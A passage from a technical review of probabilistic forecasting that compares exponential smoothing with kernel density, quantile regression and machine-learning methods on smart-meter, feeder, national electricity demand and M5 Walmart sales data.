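| CKD-WD | All, weighted by closeness in the week and in the day |
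| CKD-IC | The same type of day, weighted by closeness in time |
| CKD-Lag | All, weighted by how similar use was one week before each reading and one week before the forecast period |

KD-U ignores the time of day and serves as a simple benchmark. Over 24 weeks, KD-W has 24 readings for Wednesdays at 19:00, while KD-IC has 120 for weekdays at 19:00 and 48 for weekends. The extra readings make the density more stable if a household's weekdays are alike, but distort it if they differ. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads* also pools days, combining Mondays to Thursdays in the Australian winter to give 156 readings for each time of day. It takes logarithms first because kernel estimates work better on symmetric data.

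The four methods whose names begin with CKD use conditional kernel density estimation. They place a second kernel on a conditioning variable x, such as the time of the week:

weight(i) is proportional to K(x(i) − x)

A reading therefore counts for more if its x is close to that of the forecast period. For CKD-W, the average bandwidth for homes was 0.909 half-hours, so a reading from half an hour earlier or later in the week counts 55 percent as much as one from exactly the right time, and a reading from an hour away counts 9 percent as much. For businesses the average bandwidth was 0.488, so a reading from half an hour away counts 12 percent as much. The smaller bandwidth is plausible for a firm that opens at nine and uses far less electricity at half past eight.

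To use the daily cycle as well, CKD-WD multiplies the weight for time of week by the weight for time of day. But the same half-hour on another day of the week is at least 48 half-hours away, and with average bandwidths below one half-hour, its weight is practically zero. CKD-WD therefore uses practically no data from other days of the week and amounts to CKD-W with a narrower bandwidth, which helps to explain why the two performed alike.

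All the methods except KD-U also let the weights decay by a constant factor per week, as exponential smoothing does per period. For CKD-W the weight halved only about every twelve weeks for homes and every eight for businesses. For KD-IC on homes the weekly factor was 0.998, so a six-month-old reading still had 95 percent of the weight of a new one. The kernel densities therefore take weeks or months to respond to a change, whereas the HWT level responds within days.

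Most household readings are close to zero, where a kernel with the usual bandwidth would put probability on negative use. Arora and Taylor therefore narrow the bandwidth there. For example, if the usual bandwidth is 0.014 of the customer's maximum, they use a bandwidth of 0.005 for the density at 0.005. They make the same correction near the maximum. They then calculate each density at 100 values, 90 below the 90th percentile of the customer's readings and 10 above it, so the upper tail has the least detail.

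### Results for homes and businesses

The study shows its CRPS results in graphs and describes them in words:

| | 800 homes | 200 businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Best kernel methods | KD-IC, with four others about as good | CKD-W, CKD-WD and KD-W |
| HWT on CRPS | Not competitive | Close to the best |
| HWT on mean absolute error | A little worse than KD-IC at nearly all horizons | A little better than CKD-W up to a day ahead, and at the horizons with the largest errors |
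| HWT quantile coverage | Very good one day ahead | Good |
| KD-U on CRPS | Not competitive | Far behind |

For homes, the five leading kernel methods scored about the same even though they group the readings in different ways, so the grouping hardly matters. All five use a separate distribution for each time of day. CKD-Lag, which does not, was the worst of the conditional methods.

HWT did clearly worse than KD-IC on the CRPS but only slightly worse on absolute error, which suggests that its main fault was the spread or shape of its distributions rather than their centre. Shape may also explain part of the small gap in absolute error, because the researchers used the median as the point forecast, and a normal distribution puts the median too high when consumption is right-skewed.

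Three things may explain why the coverage for homes was very good although the CRPS was poor. All forecasts start at midnight, so the one-day-ahead coverage applies only to use around midnight, and the quantiles could have been wrong at 4:00 or 19:00. The figures are also averages over 800 homes, so quantiles that are too high for some homes can offset those that are too low for others. Finally, a forecast can have the right coverage without being sharp.

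Arora and Taylor attribute HWT's better result for businesses to seasonality. HWT assumes that a series has prominent cycles, which most of the businesses have, while household use is more volatile and harder to model. KD-U's poor score on businesses supports this, since ignoring the time of day worsened its forecasts much more for businesses than for homes. The study does not include a more direct test, such as ranking all 1,000 meters by the strength of their cycles and checking whether HWT does better on those with stronger cycles.

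Persistence may also contribute. The higher r shows that a business's deviations last longer than a home's. HWT uses these deviations, while the kernel methods ignore the latest readings. If a firm was unusually busy all Tuesday, HWT raises its level before forecasting Wednesday, whereas KD-W adds that day to its collection of Tuesdays. This would fit with HWT's small advantage at horizons under a day.

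### Was the comparison fair?

The kernel methods, unlike HWT, were tuned to the CRPS, the score used to compare all the methods. Arora and Taylor chose the kernel bandwidths and decay factors that gave the lowest CRPS in July, then judged every method by its CRPS in August. They fitted HWT by maximising a Gaussian likelihood, which amounts to minimising squared errors and setting the standard deviation to the errors' typical size.

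If the errors had been normal, the choice between CRPS and likelihood would have made little difference. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) fitted normal distributions to 1,000 simulated samples of 500 values by both criteria, and the likelihood estimates of the standard deviation were only slightly less variable. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, compared the criteria for regression models whose spread can vary. According to R-bloggers' *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), they found that fitting by CRPS is more robust to a wrong distribution, while likelihood is slightly more efficient under the right one. The criterion therefore matters more for household electricity use, which is clearly not normally distributed.

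An invented home shows how much might be at stake. In three quarters of its half-hours the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kWh, and in the remaining busy quarter 0.6 kWh. The point forecasts are the same in every row, and only the stated spread changes:

| Stated spread | Quiet hours (kWh) | Busy hours (kWh) | Expected CRPS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for quiet and busy hours | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.127 | – |
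| Constant, fitted by CRPS | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.146 | +15% |
| Constant, fitted by likelihood | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.155 | +22% |

Fitting by maximum likelihood makes the spread too wide for most of the day because a few large errors dominate the sum of squared errors. Fitting by CRPS would recover less than a third of the lost accuracy in this example. Most of the loss comes from HWT's use of one spread for the whole day, which the best kernel methods avoid. Night-time readings close to zero add to the loss because normal errors put some probability below zero. Arora and Taylor describe a boundary correction only for the kernel methods.

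An electricity supplier with millions of meters can't fit a model to each one separately, so Arora and Taylor fitted every method to at most 10 percent of the customers in each category and gave the rest the median parameter values. The 18 residential categories were the trial's combinations of tariff and feedback, plus the control group and a weekend tariff. Excluding the control group, there were 580 homes in 17 categories, or about 34 per category, so the parameters for a typical category came from about three homes. For businesses, they came from about four firms. Customers in the same category were on the same plan but did not necessarily use electricity in similar ways.

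Sharing parameters between customers does not necessarily make forecasts worse. Arora and Taylor cite an earlier study in which the most common parameter values gave better forecasts than values optimised for each series. But sharing may affect the two kinds of method unequally. A kernel density takes its shape from the customer's own readings, even if the bandwidth comes from another customer. The spread of an HWT forecast depends directly on the standard deviation of its errors, and Arora and Taylor do not say whether they used a separate value for each customer or one for the whole category. If they used one for the category, the HWT densities would have been too wide for homes with steady consumption and too narrow for homes with erratic consumption.

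Given these choices, it is unclear how well an improved HWT would have done. One option is to take logarithms to stabilise the variance, as Taylor had done with the helpline series, although zero readings would complicate this for meters. Another is to draw the simulated errors from past errors at the same time of day. Arora and Taylor named KD-IC after an exponential smoothing method that gives each type of day its own cycle, but they did not include that method in the comparison. They also did not include a seasonal naive density or test whether the differences could be due to chance.

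Irish homes need little heating in August, which makes consumption easier to forecast, but it also means the test doesn't show how the methods perform on cold winter evenings. Holidays make forecasting harder, because a household's consumption changes abruptly when it leaves for two weeks. This should favour HWT, which adapts faster.

Ben Taieb and colleagues nevertheless later cited the residential result as support for using kernel densities on single meters. For groups of homes, they used HWT with resampled errors. Their choice of method is reasonable for homes, but the evidence against HWT applies to the version with constant normal errors. It is weaker evidence against using smoothing to track the level and the cycles.

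### The tariff exercise

Arora and Taylor also asked what a household could gain from a density forecast. They let each of the 580 homes on time-of-use tariffs choose a new tariff every Sunday at midnight for four weeks. The options were the trial's five tariffs and a flat one that the researchers added. For each half-hour, they drew values from the forecast distribution of use and multiplied them by the price to get a distribution of cost. Night runs from 23:00 to 8:00 and peak from 17:00 to 19:00 on weekdays. The weekend tariff charges the night price all weekend.

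The last column below gives the average price for an invented home that uses the same amount every day, 20 percent of it at night, and 9 percent of its weekly total at peak times:

| Tariff (cents per kWh) | Day | Peak | Night | Average for the invented home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 20 | 12 | 14.1 |
| B | 13.5 | 26 | 11 | 14.1 |
| C | 13 | 32 | 10 | 14.1 |
| D | 12.5 | 38 | 9 | 14.1 |
| Weekend | 14 | 38 | 10 | 14.4 |
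| Flat (added) | 13.25 | 13.25 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

The researchers tried three rules for choosing a tariff and compared the actual cost with that of staying on the allocated one:

| Rule: choose the tariff with the lowest | Homes that saved | Homes that lost | Average saving over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 74.1% | 10.0% | €1.68 |
| 75% quantile of cost | 90.2% | 4.3% | €2.02 |
| 95% quantile of cost | 92.1% | 3.8% | €2.11 |

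Arora and Taylor take the larger savings under the quantile rules to illustrate the value of density forecasts. But if the forecast means had been right, choosing the lowest mean would have saved the most on average. The result therefore suggests that the means were inaccurate, or that four weeks in one month were too few to compare the rules reliably.

The flat tariff offers a simpler explanation. For the invented home, it is about 6 percent cheaper than tariffs A to D, so a home using 300 kWh over four weeks would save roughly €2.60 without any forecast. A rule based on high quantiles avoids tariffs with an expensive peak, so it probably picks the flat one more often. Homes that use very little at peak times would do better on tariff D, and a forecast could help identify them. To measure the benefit of forecasting, the researchers would have needed to compare their rules with putting everyone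 on the flat tariff, or with choosing whichever tariff would have been cheapest the week before.

Arora and Taylor report no tariff choices based on HWT densities, so the exercise also did not measure any value over HWT. That comparison would have been informative because the range of possible weekly bills depends on how use in different half-hours moves together. HWT's simulated paths include this dependence, whereas the kernel methods produce a separate distribution for each half-hour, and independent draws from these would probably make the range too narrow.

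## From single meters to feeders and grid totals

On the Irish smart meter data, double seasonal smoothing (HWT) predicted the centre of household consumption almost as well as the best kernel method, but its assumption of normal errors with constant variance gave poor density forecasts. Both results can change for the total demand of many homes, because it is smoother, less skewed and more regular than demand at a single meter.

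### How relative error falls with size

Suppose that each home has mean use m, that its forecast error has standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two homes have correlation c. The error for N homes together, relative to their total use, then has the standard deviation

(s/m) × √[(1 − c)/N + c]

If the correlation c between homes is zero, the relative error of the total follows the square-root rule for independent homes. If c is positive, the relative error can't fall below (s/m)·√c, however many homes are included. Since s/m is the relative error for one home, a correlation of only 0.01 keeps the relative error of the total at or above a tenth of that value.

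Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, found a curve of this form in data from more than 180,000 Californian customers. They formed random groups of one to 100,000 homes and forecast each group's hourly use a day ahead. For a group averaging W kWh per hour, the error was about √(3562/W + 41.9) percent. The average home used 1.05 kWh per hour, so W is close to the number of homes in the group.

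| Average use of the group (kWh per hour) | Error without the floor | Error from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 6.5% |

The two terms under the root are equal at about 80 homes, and the curve is almost flat beyond 1,000 homes. A correlation of about 0.012 between homes would produce the same curve.

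But part of the floor comes from the forecasting method. Sevlian and Rajagopal also used several models to forecast one hour ahead. According to their fitted curves, a model that used the last three hours and one that used only the last hour both had an error of about 54 percent for a single home. For a group using 100,000 kWh per hour, the three-hour model's error was 1.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the one-hour model. A benchmark for point forecasts that is hard to beat for households may therefore be easy to beat for totals.

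Surprises that homes share, such as an unexpectedly cold evening, stop the percentage error from falling below a certain level as the group grows. Habits that repeat every day do not have this effect, because a seasonal method can forecast them. Lee and Drouin (2025), in *Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models*, separated the effect of shared surprises from ordinary averaging. When they took all the buildings in a group from the same hour, the percentage error levelled off and was still 28.8 percent for electricity at 2,500 buildings. The error fell rapidly with group size when they took the buildings from different periods, which removed the shared weather.

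Adding up homes also makes the distribution less skewed. If homes are independent, skewness falls with the square root of their number, so the total for 100 homes is a tenth as skewed as the consumption of one. This should help HWT, whose normal errors suit a total better than a single household.

### One hundred feeders in Bracknell

Haben and colleagues included HWT in a 2018 comparison on 100 low-voltage feeders in Bracknell, a town in southern England. Of these, 83 served only homes, 45 on average. The hourly data began in March 2014, and the test covered 53 days in October and November 2015, with forecasts up to four days ahead. The researchers fitted HWT to each feeder separately and simulated 1,000 paths to get its density. The scores below are percentages of each feeder's average hourly load:

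| Method | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 18.9 | – |
| Average of the same hour over the last four weeks | 16.5 | – |
| All values from the same hour of the week over a year | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Kernel density, same hour of the week | 19.4 | 13.8 |
| Conditional kernel density, weighted by closeness in the week | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Quantile regression with trend and seasons | 15.4 | 11.0 |
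| HWT | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Autoregression around a weekly and yearly profile | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Autoregression around a weekly profile | 14.7 | 10.3 |

The best method, which forecasts deviations from an average week using earlier deviations, beat HWT by 2 percent on absolute error and 7 percent on the CRPS. HWT achieved 92 percent of the best method's improvement in absolute error over the forecast that repeats last week, and 67 percent of its improvement in the CRPS over the forecast based on a year of past values.

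As with the household meters, HWT's weakness was mostly in its spread. For a correct normal forecast, the CRPS is 0.71 times the absolute error. This ratio was 0.70 for the best method and 0.74 for HWT. If HWT had reached 0.71 with the same point forecasts, its CRPS would have been about 10.6, closing more than half of the gap. HWT again used one constant spread, while the density version of the autoregression lets the spread vary with the time of day and week and takes the shape of the distribution from past errors.

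The kernel methods, which performed best on Irish homes, were clearly worse than HWT here. The simpler one also had a ratio of 0.71, so its forecasts were badly centred, with an absolute error 29 percent above that of HWT. But these kernel methods were weaker than the Irish versions, which gave recent weeks more weight. In Bracknell, one version weighted all past weeks equally, another favoured the same time of year, and the conditional one had no decay. This is good evidence that a method for feeders has to follow recent changes, but it doesn't show that kernel methods can't do so.

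HWT's good scores also suggest that the wrong seasonal lags in the paper's equations, noted earlier, were only a misprint.

For the 88 feeders that followed a common pattern, the percentage error was proportional to average daily demand to the power of −0.47, close to the −0.5 expected if customers were independent and identical. Doubling a feeder's demand therefore cuts its relative error by about 28 percent. The largest feeder used about 78 kWh per hour, just below the point where the two terms in the Californian formula are equal, so it makes sense that errors shared across customers had little effect on the exponent. Seven of the feeders that did not fit the pattern probably had many overnight storage heaters, which raise demand without adding customers and so leave the feeder as volatile as a smaller one.

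Haben and colleagues found that the point score and the CRPS were almost perfectly correlated across feeders (0.995 for one of the autoregressions), and they suggest that point scores could substitute for density scores. But the correlation arises mainly because some feeders are harder to forecast than others, and it doesn't mean that both scores rank methods alike. HWT, for example, beat the quantile regression on absolute error but narrowly lost to it on the CRPS.

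#### Temperature

HWT uses no weather data, which could be a serious handicap if demand depends on temperature. In Bracknell, the average correlation between load and temperature at a given hour was −0.47. Yet adding temperature forecasts to the other methods hardly helped:

| Method | Percentage error without temperature | With forecast temperature | With actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, weekly profile | 14.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
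| Autoregression, weekly and yearly profile | 14.6 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Quantile regression with trend and seasons | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Conditional kernel density | 16.5 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

Inaccurate weather forecasts can't explain this, because using the actual temperatures gave no better results. Haben and colleagues think that temperature mostly served as a stand-in for the time of year. This would explain why it reduced accuracy most in the autoregression without a yearly profile, which had no other way to represent the seasons. They warn against extending the result to other places, since the test covered one small area and less than two months. The result could be different in a cold January or in a town with electric heating.

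#### Larger and newer feeder data

*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) covers a full year of day-ahead forecasts for 485 British feeders, 387 British substations and 115 Swiss postcode areas. It does not test exponential smoothing, but its simplest benchmark, the average of the same half-hour over the last seven days, resembles smoothing with equal weights. Compared with this average, the pre-trained model Chronos-2 had a 3 percent higher error for feeders, an equal error for substations and a 24 percent lower error for postcode areas. This fits the Californian result that better methods gain more on larger groups, although the postcode areas are also in a different country from the feeders.

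At times of high demand, Chronos-2 had a 31 to 34 percent lower error at all three levels. The comparison favours Chronos-2 because the researchers used its 65% or 70% quantile as the point forecast, which raises every forecast. They also selected the high-demand periods by the actual outcome, which makes a method that forecasts too high look good. Pinball loss over all periods would have been a fairer test of the upper quantiles.

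### Quantile regression on Irish meters

*Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression* (Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues, 2016) compares single meters with large groups, using data from the Irish trial. The study took 1,000 single meters from 3,639 homes with complete records and formed 100 totals from the same homes, each the sum of 1,000 randomly chosen meters. It trained its models on twelve months of data, tested them on about five, and forecast consumption up to a day ahead.

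Their method fits a separate model for each of 21 quantiles. Each model is a sum of simple functions that each take one input, such as the time of day, the temperature or use in one of the last twelve half-hours. The program builds the sum by boosting. It starts from a constant, checks whether each past outcome lies above or below the current quantile estimate, and finds the simple function that best predicts this. It then adds 30 percent of that function and repeats, up to 200 times.

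The study had three benchmarks, none of them exponential smoothing:

| Benchmark | Single meters | Totals of 1,000 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of all past readings | Worst CRPS | Poor |
| Quantiles of past readings at the same time of day | Close to quantile regression after the first few hours | Poor |
| Normal distribution with a boosted mean and variance | Worse than quantile regression, with densities too narrow | Best CRPS |

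The paper gives its CRPS results as graphs. On single meters, quantile regression scored best, but its advantage over the time-of-day quantiles was small beyond the first few hours, because a household's recent use is a poor guide to its use that evening. Recent demand was much more informative for totals, and the two benchmarks that did not use it scored much worse. The normal model beat quantile regression on totals because quantile regression's densities were wider than necessary.

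These results suggest that HWT should do well on totals, since it uses recent demand and can assume normal errors. But they don't show how much quantile regression improves on HWT at either level. Readers also can't combine the ranking with the one from Arora and Taylor's study, which used different months, homes and forecast times. The regression models also used actual temperatures from Dublin airport, which a real forecaster would not have. Any two of the 100 totals share about 27 percent of their meters, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent totals would.

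### Making forecasts add up

A grid company needs forecasts for feeders, towns and regions, and they should be coherent, meaning that the forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. Forecasts made separately for each series generally don't add up. Retailers face the same problem with products and stores.

Summing the household forecasts restores it, but often makes the forecast of the total much less accurate. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short term load forecasting* (2025), several neural networks forecast single homes, and the summed household forecasts were worse than a seasonal naive forecast of the total. The networks underestimated spikes, so many of the household errors had the same sign and did not cancel. Skewed data can cause this even when each forecast is a correct median. For the log-normal home from earlier, the median is 22 percent below the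 mean.

In 2020, Ben Taieb and colleagues tested a better method on 1,578 British homes. They grouped the homes by location into 40 small areas, 11 larger ones, three counties and one region. They made a separate base forecast for each series, using kernel densities for the single meters and HWT with resampled errors for the 55 totals.

The fitted parameters show why HWT suits totals better. For a group of ten meters, 40 percent of a deviation carried over to the next half-hour, so almost nothing was left after three hours. For all 1,578 meters, 86 percent carried over, and 41 percent was left after three hours. The latest reading therefore improves forecasts of a regional total much further ahead.

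To make the means add up, the researchers used a method called MinT, which revises all the forecasts together to minimise the sum of their error variances. A small example shows how it works if the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the base forecasts are 10 kWh for home A, 12 for home B and 25 for their total, with error variances of 9, 9 and 12. The parts fall 3 kWh short of the total. MinT divides this gap in proportion to the variances, so that the least reliable forecast moves the most:

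| | Base forecast | Error variance | Change | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 10 | 9 | +0.9 | 10.9 |
| Home B | 12 | 9 | +0.9 | 12.9 |
| Total | 25 | 12 | −1.2 | 23.8 |

To produce coherent densities, the program then shifts each household's distribution to its revised mean and draws a sample from it. Adding independent draws would again make the total's distribution too narrow, so the program reorders the draws to match past patterns across homes. If two homes were both near the top of their forecast distributions in some past half-hour, it pairs a high draw for one with a high draw for the other. It does this within each small area, adds up the matched draws, and then does the same for the areas within each larger area. This avoids modeling the dependence among all 1,578 homes at once.

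The full method had a better CRPS than the base forecasts for almost all groups and times of day, but a slightly worse one for single meters. The base forecasts for groups came from HWT, so the method improved on exponential smoothing for those groups. However, it also used the HWT forecasts as inputs, so the gain measures the value of combining information across the hierarchy, not of replacing HWT. Simply summing the household forecasts gave worse results than HWT for medium and large groups. The study did not include kernel densities for the totals or HWT for single homes, so it does not show whether each method was the best choice for its level.

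### National demand and the operator's forecast

At the national level, forecasters can also compare their results with the next-day demand forecast published by the company that runs the high-voltage grid, usually free of charge. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that this forecast's parameters are not public, so outsiders cannot retrain it. The same paper cites research in which most of these forecasts beat a daily naive forecast but had strongly autocorrelated errors, which others could use to improve them.

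Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026), in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, turned operators' point forecasts into density forecasts for Germany, Poland and New England and tested them over five years. They first corrected the operator's forecast with a simple regression on earlier forecasts, earlier demand, temperature and the day of the week. They then tried LASSO, a regression that starts with many inputs (175 here) and drops those that add little. Their simplest density method added the quantiles of past errors to the point forecast. The most accurate methods were regressions that model the parameters of a distribution, such as its centre and spread.

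| | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean absolute error (MW)** | | | |
| Operator's forecast | 2,007 | 505 | 477 |
| Corrected by simple regression | 1,490 | 353 | 203 |
| Corrected by LASSO | 1,386 | 344 | 151 |
| **Average pinball loss (MW)** | | | |
| Operator's forecast plus past errors | 721 | 153 | 94 |
| LASSO forecast plus past errors | 506 | 124 | 56 |
| Best density regression | 485 | 119 | 53 |

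The best density method had 23 to 43 percent lower pinball loss than the uncorrected operator forecast, but correcting the point forecast accounted for 83 to 94 percent of that gain. With the corrected point forecast, the more elaborate density model improved on using past errors by only 4 to 5 percent. A study that compared the density model only with the uncorrected operator forecast would greatly overstate the model's value.

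Chęć and colleagues did not include exponential smoothing or a naive forecast, so we can't tell from their results whether the operator's forecast is harder to beat than HWT. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a live test in which every method must forecast the next day before the electricity market closes. In Belgium, the Netherlands, France and the German market area, the operators' load forecasts had about 0.6 times the error of repeating last week's values. The closest single pre-trained models had 4 to 6 percent more error than the operators, which is within the margin of uncertainty. These models did slightly better than the operators in three of the areas but 41 to 59 percent worse in France.

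The organisers included ETS at first but dropped it within weeks as "not competitive". The operator's forecast was clearly the more demanding reference in this test, but the conditions were unfavourable to ETS. It had only 28 days of quarter-hourly data and, as a standard ETS model, could track only one cycle. Repeating yesterday's load gave almost twice the error of repeating last week's, so a model that captures only the daily cycle starts at a large disadvantage. HWT would not have had this problem, but it was not entered.

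The lack of weather data probably wasn't the cause either. Pre-trained models that used only past load came close to the operators' accuracy, and adding weather forecasts changed their load errors little in most cases. But the test covered only October and early November, when heating and cooling probably matter less than in midwinter or summer.

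## Walmart unit sales in the M5 Uncertainty competition

Like electricity use, shop sales become smoother as more are added together. The fifth M competition (M5) tested forecasts of daily sales at the US retailer Walmart, from one product in one store up to the total for ten stores. It ran from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, as two parallel contests on the same data. Entrants submitted point forecasts in the Accuracy contest and quantiles in the Uncertainty contest.

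### Nine quantiles for 42,840 series

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe the data, which cover 3,049 food, household and hobby products in California, Texas and Wisconsin over more than five years. Each product in each store has its own series. The organisers added these series up in eleven ways, which gives twelve levels:

| Level | What each series contains | Number of series |
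|---|---|---|
| 1 | All products in all stores | 1 |
| 2–3 | All products in one state or one store | 13 |
| 4–5 | One category or department in all stores | 10 |
| 6–9 | One category or department in one state or one store | 130 |
| 10 | One product in all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | One product in one state | 9,147 |
| 12 | One product in one store | 30,490 |

Entrants to the Uncertainty contest had to forecast nine quantiles of unit sales for each of the next 28 days. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) lists them as 0.5, 2.5, 16.5, 25, 50, 75, 83.5, 97.5 and 99.5 percent, which are the median and the limits of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. A full entry contained almost 10.8 million numbers. Entrants could use past sales, prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which stores accepted payment with federal food assistance.

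The organisers ranked the entries by the weighted scaled pinball loss, for which *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives the formula. For one quantile of one series,

scaled loss = average pinball loss over the 28 days ÷ average absolute change in past sales from one day to the next

The divisor uses only the days from the first recorded sale onward, so the empty days before a product's launch do not shrink it. The program averages the scaled loss over the nine quantiles and then over all series, weighting each series by its dollar sales in the 28 days before the forecast.

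The earlier example product sells nothing on 60% of days, one unit on 20% and two units on 20%. If its daily sales are independent, they change by an average of 0.8 units from one day to the next. The correct quantiles are zero up to the median, one unit at the 75% level and two units at higher levels. The scaled loss is 0.37 on a day with two sales and 0.09 on a day with none. It averages 0.158 over many days, so even a forecast with the correct quantiles scores well above zero.

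Each series is weighted by its sales in dollars, which add up to the same amount at every level, so each level counts for one twelfth of the overall score. The single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together, and the 154 series at levels 1 to 9 carry three quarters of the weight. The score for total sales (level 1) rests on only 28 daily outcomes. Sales would exceed a correct 99.5% quantile on about one day in 200, so the competition hardly tests that quantile for total sales.

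Another proper score might have ranked the best entries differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the quantiles of the 50 best entries into full distributions and rescored them. The logarithmic score tended to favour entries with wide distributions, while the CRPS, which is closely related to the contest's score, favoured narrow ones.

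### Exponential smoothing against the best entries

The organisers ran six benchmarks: the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, simple exponential smoothing (SES), ETS, ARIMA and a kernel density estimate. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* describes the sixth-placed entry and gives its score at each level and its percentage lead over each benchmark. The benchmark scores below are calculated from those scores and leads, and are approximate because the leads are given as whole percentages. The paper gives only overall scores for the winner and the runner-up.

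| Method | All levels | Total sales (level 1) | One product in one store (level 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Everyday Low SPLices) | 0.154 | not given | not given |
| Runner-up (GoodsForecast) | 0.159 | not given | not given |
| Sixth place | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.264 |
| ARIMA | 0.205 | 0.159 | 0.303 |
| ETS | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.362 |
| SES | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.307 |
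| Kernel density | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.311 |
| Naive | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.489 |

Ziel names ARIMA as the best benchmark, but its overall lead over ETS is too small to matter. ETS scored slightly better at both the highest and the lowest level. The winner's loss was about 25 percent lower than that of ETS, similar to the 23 percent difference in M4. ETS improved on the seasonal naive forecast by about half as much as the winner did.

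The gap is much smaller at level 12, where the sixth-placed entry had the best score and beat ETS by about 12 percent. ETS achieved 63 percent of that entry's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. For total sales, the same entry beat ETS by 42 percent. Nearly nine tenths of its overall lead over ETS came from the 154 aggregated series, although it was designed mainly for single products.

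Calendar effects probably explain much of the gap at the higher levels. Total sales follow the day of the week, the season, holidays and the dates of food assistance payments quite closely, and a standard ETS model can track only one of these cycles. For a product that sells once every few days, chance hides most of these effects. Similarly, SES, which has no weekly cycle, had a loss almost five times that of ETS for total sales but only about 2 percent higher for single products.

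Averaged over all levels, the entry's lead over ETS also varied by quantile, from 17 percent at the median to 24 percent at the 97.5% quantile and 29 percent at the 99.5% quantile. A shop that wants to avoid empty shelves needs the upper quantiles, so the overall score may understate what the shop would gain from the entry's forecasts. But the four outermost quantiles together make up only 11 percent of the entry's loss, so entrants had little incentive to improve them.

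### The Accuracy contest and the 7.5 percent

Exponential smoothing looks stronger in the Accuracy contest. Of 5,507 teams, only 415, or 7.5 percent, beat the best of the 24 benchmarks, which let software choose an ETS model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts for the higher levels. The error measure is the root mean squared error, divided by that of the naive forecast on past data and weighted by dollar sales:

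| Method | All levels | Total sales | One product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| ETS, added up from level 12 | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.915 |
| ETS, fitted to total sales and divided up | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.915 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| SES, added up from level 12 | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| Naive | 1.752 | 1.967 | 1.253 |

The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Im trained 220 such models and averaged six of them for each series. The averaged forecasts had 22 percent lower error than ETS overall, but only 3 percent lower error at level 12.

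In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) calculated that the winner had a lower squared error than ETS on 58.5 percent of the series. ETS beat all of the top five on 19.3 percent. Makridakis and colleagues report that ETS had a better average rank over all series than nine of the 50 best entries, including the runner-up. The leading teams had concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products, which carry the most weight in the scoring.

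The 7.5 percent figure is partly due to how little work many teams did. Most made only one submission, and more than half of all teams did worse than even the naive forecast. Others did not enter their most accurate submission. If every team had done so, 12.2 percent would have beaten ETS. Kolassa accepts that some teams may have lost interest, but replies that beating ETS evidently takes more than assembling a standard machine-learning program.

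Kolassa also doubts that Walmart is typical. It keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes sales easier to forecast from their own past. Most retailers rely on promotions, which change the variance of sales as well as the mean. Even at Walmart, outside information helped somewhat. When the organisers added inputs for special events and food assistance days to the ETS model for total sales, its overall error fell by 6 percent.

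These results are weak evidence about the quality of density forecasts. Squared error tests only the mean, so a forecast of 0.6 units a day for the example product is the best possible, whatever the forecaster believes about the chance of selling two. Squared error also barely separates good forecasts of sparse sales from mediocre ones. Because sales vary by chance, even the best possible forecast has a root mean squared error of 0.80 units, while a forecast of 0.8 units, a third too high, has an error of 0.82. This helps to explain why the winner's lead at level 12 was so small.

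The third reason is that ETS did well in the Accuracy contest partly because the mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts. Adding up 30,490 separate forecasts predicted total sales better than an ETS model fitted to the total. Quantiles can't be added this way, because the sum of the 99.5% quantiles would be far above any plausible total when thousands of products do not all reach peak sales on the same day.

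### Normal quantiles for small counts

Kolassa objected to the benchmarks in the Uncertainty contest because they calculated each quantile as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as for a normal distribution. For a product that sells a few units a day, this gives fractions of units and even negative sales, which Kolassa says makes no sense for counts. He grants that normal errors make it easy to derive distributions for the higher levels of aggregation.

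The example product shows how much this might cost. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation 0.8:

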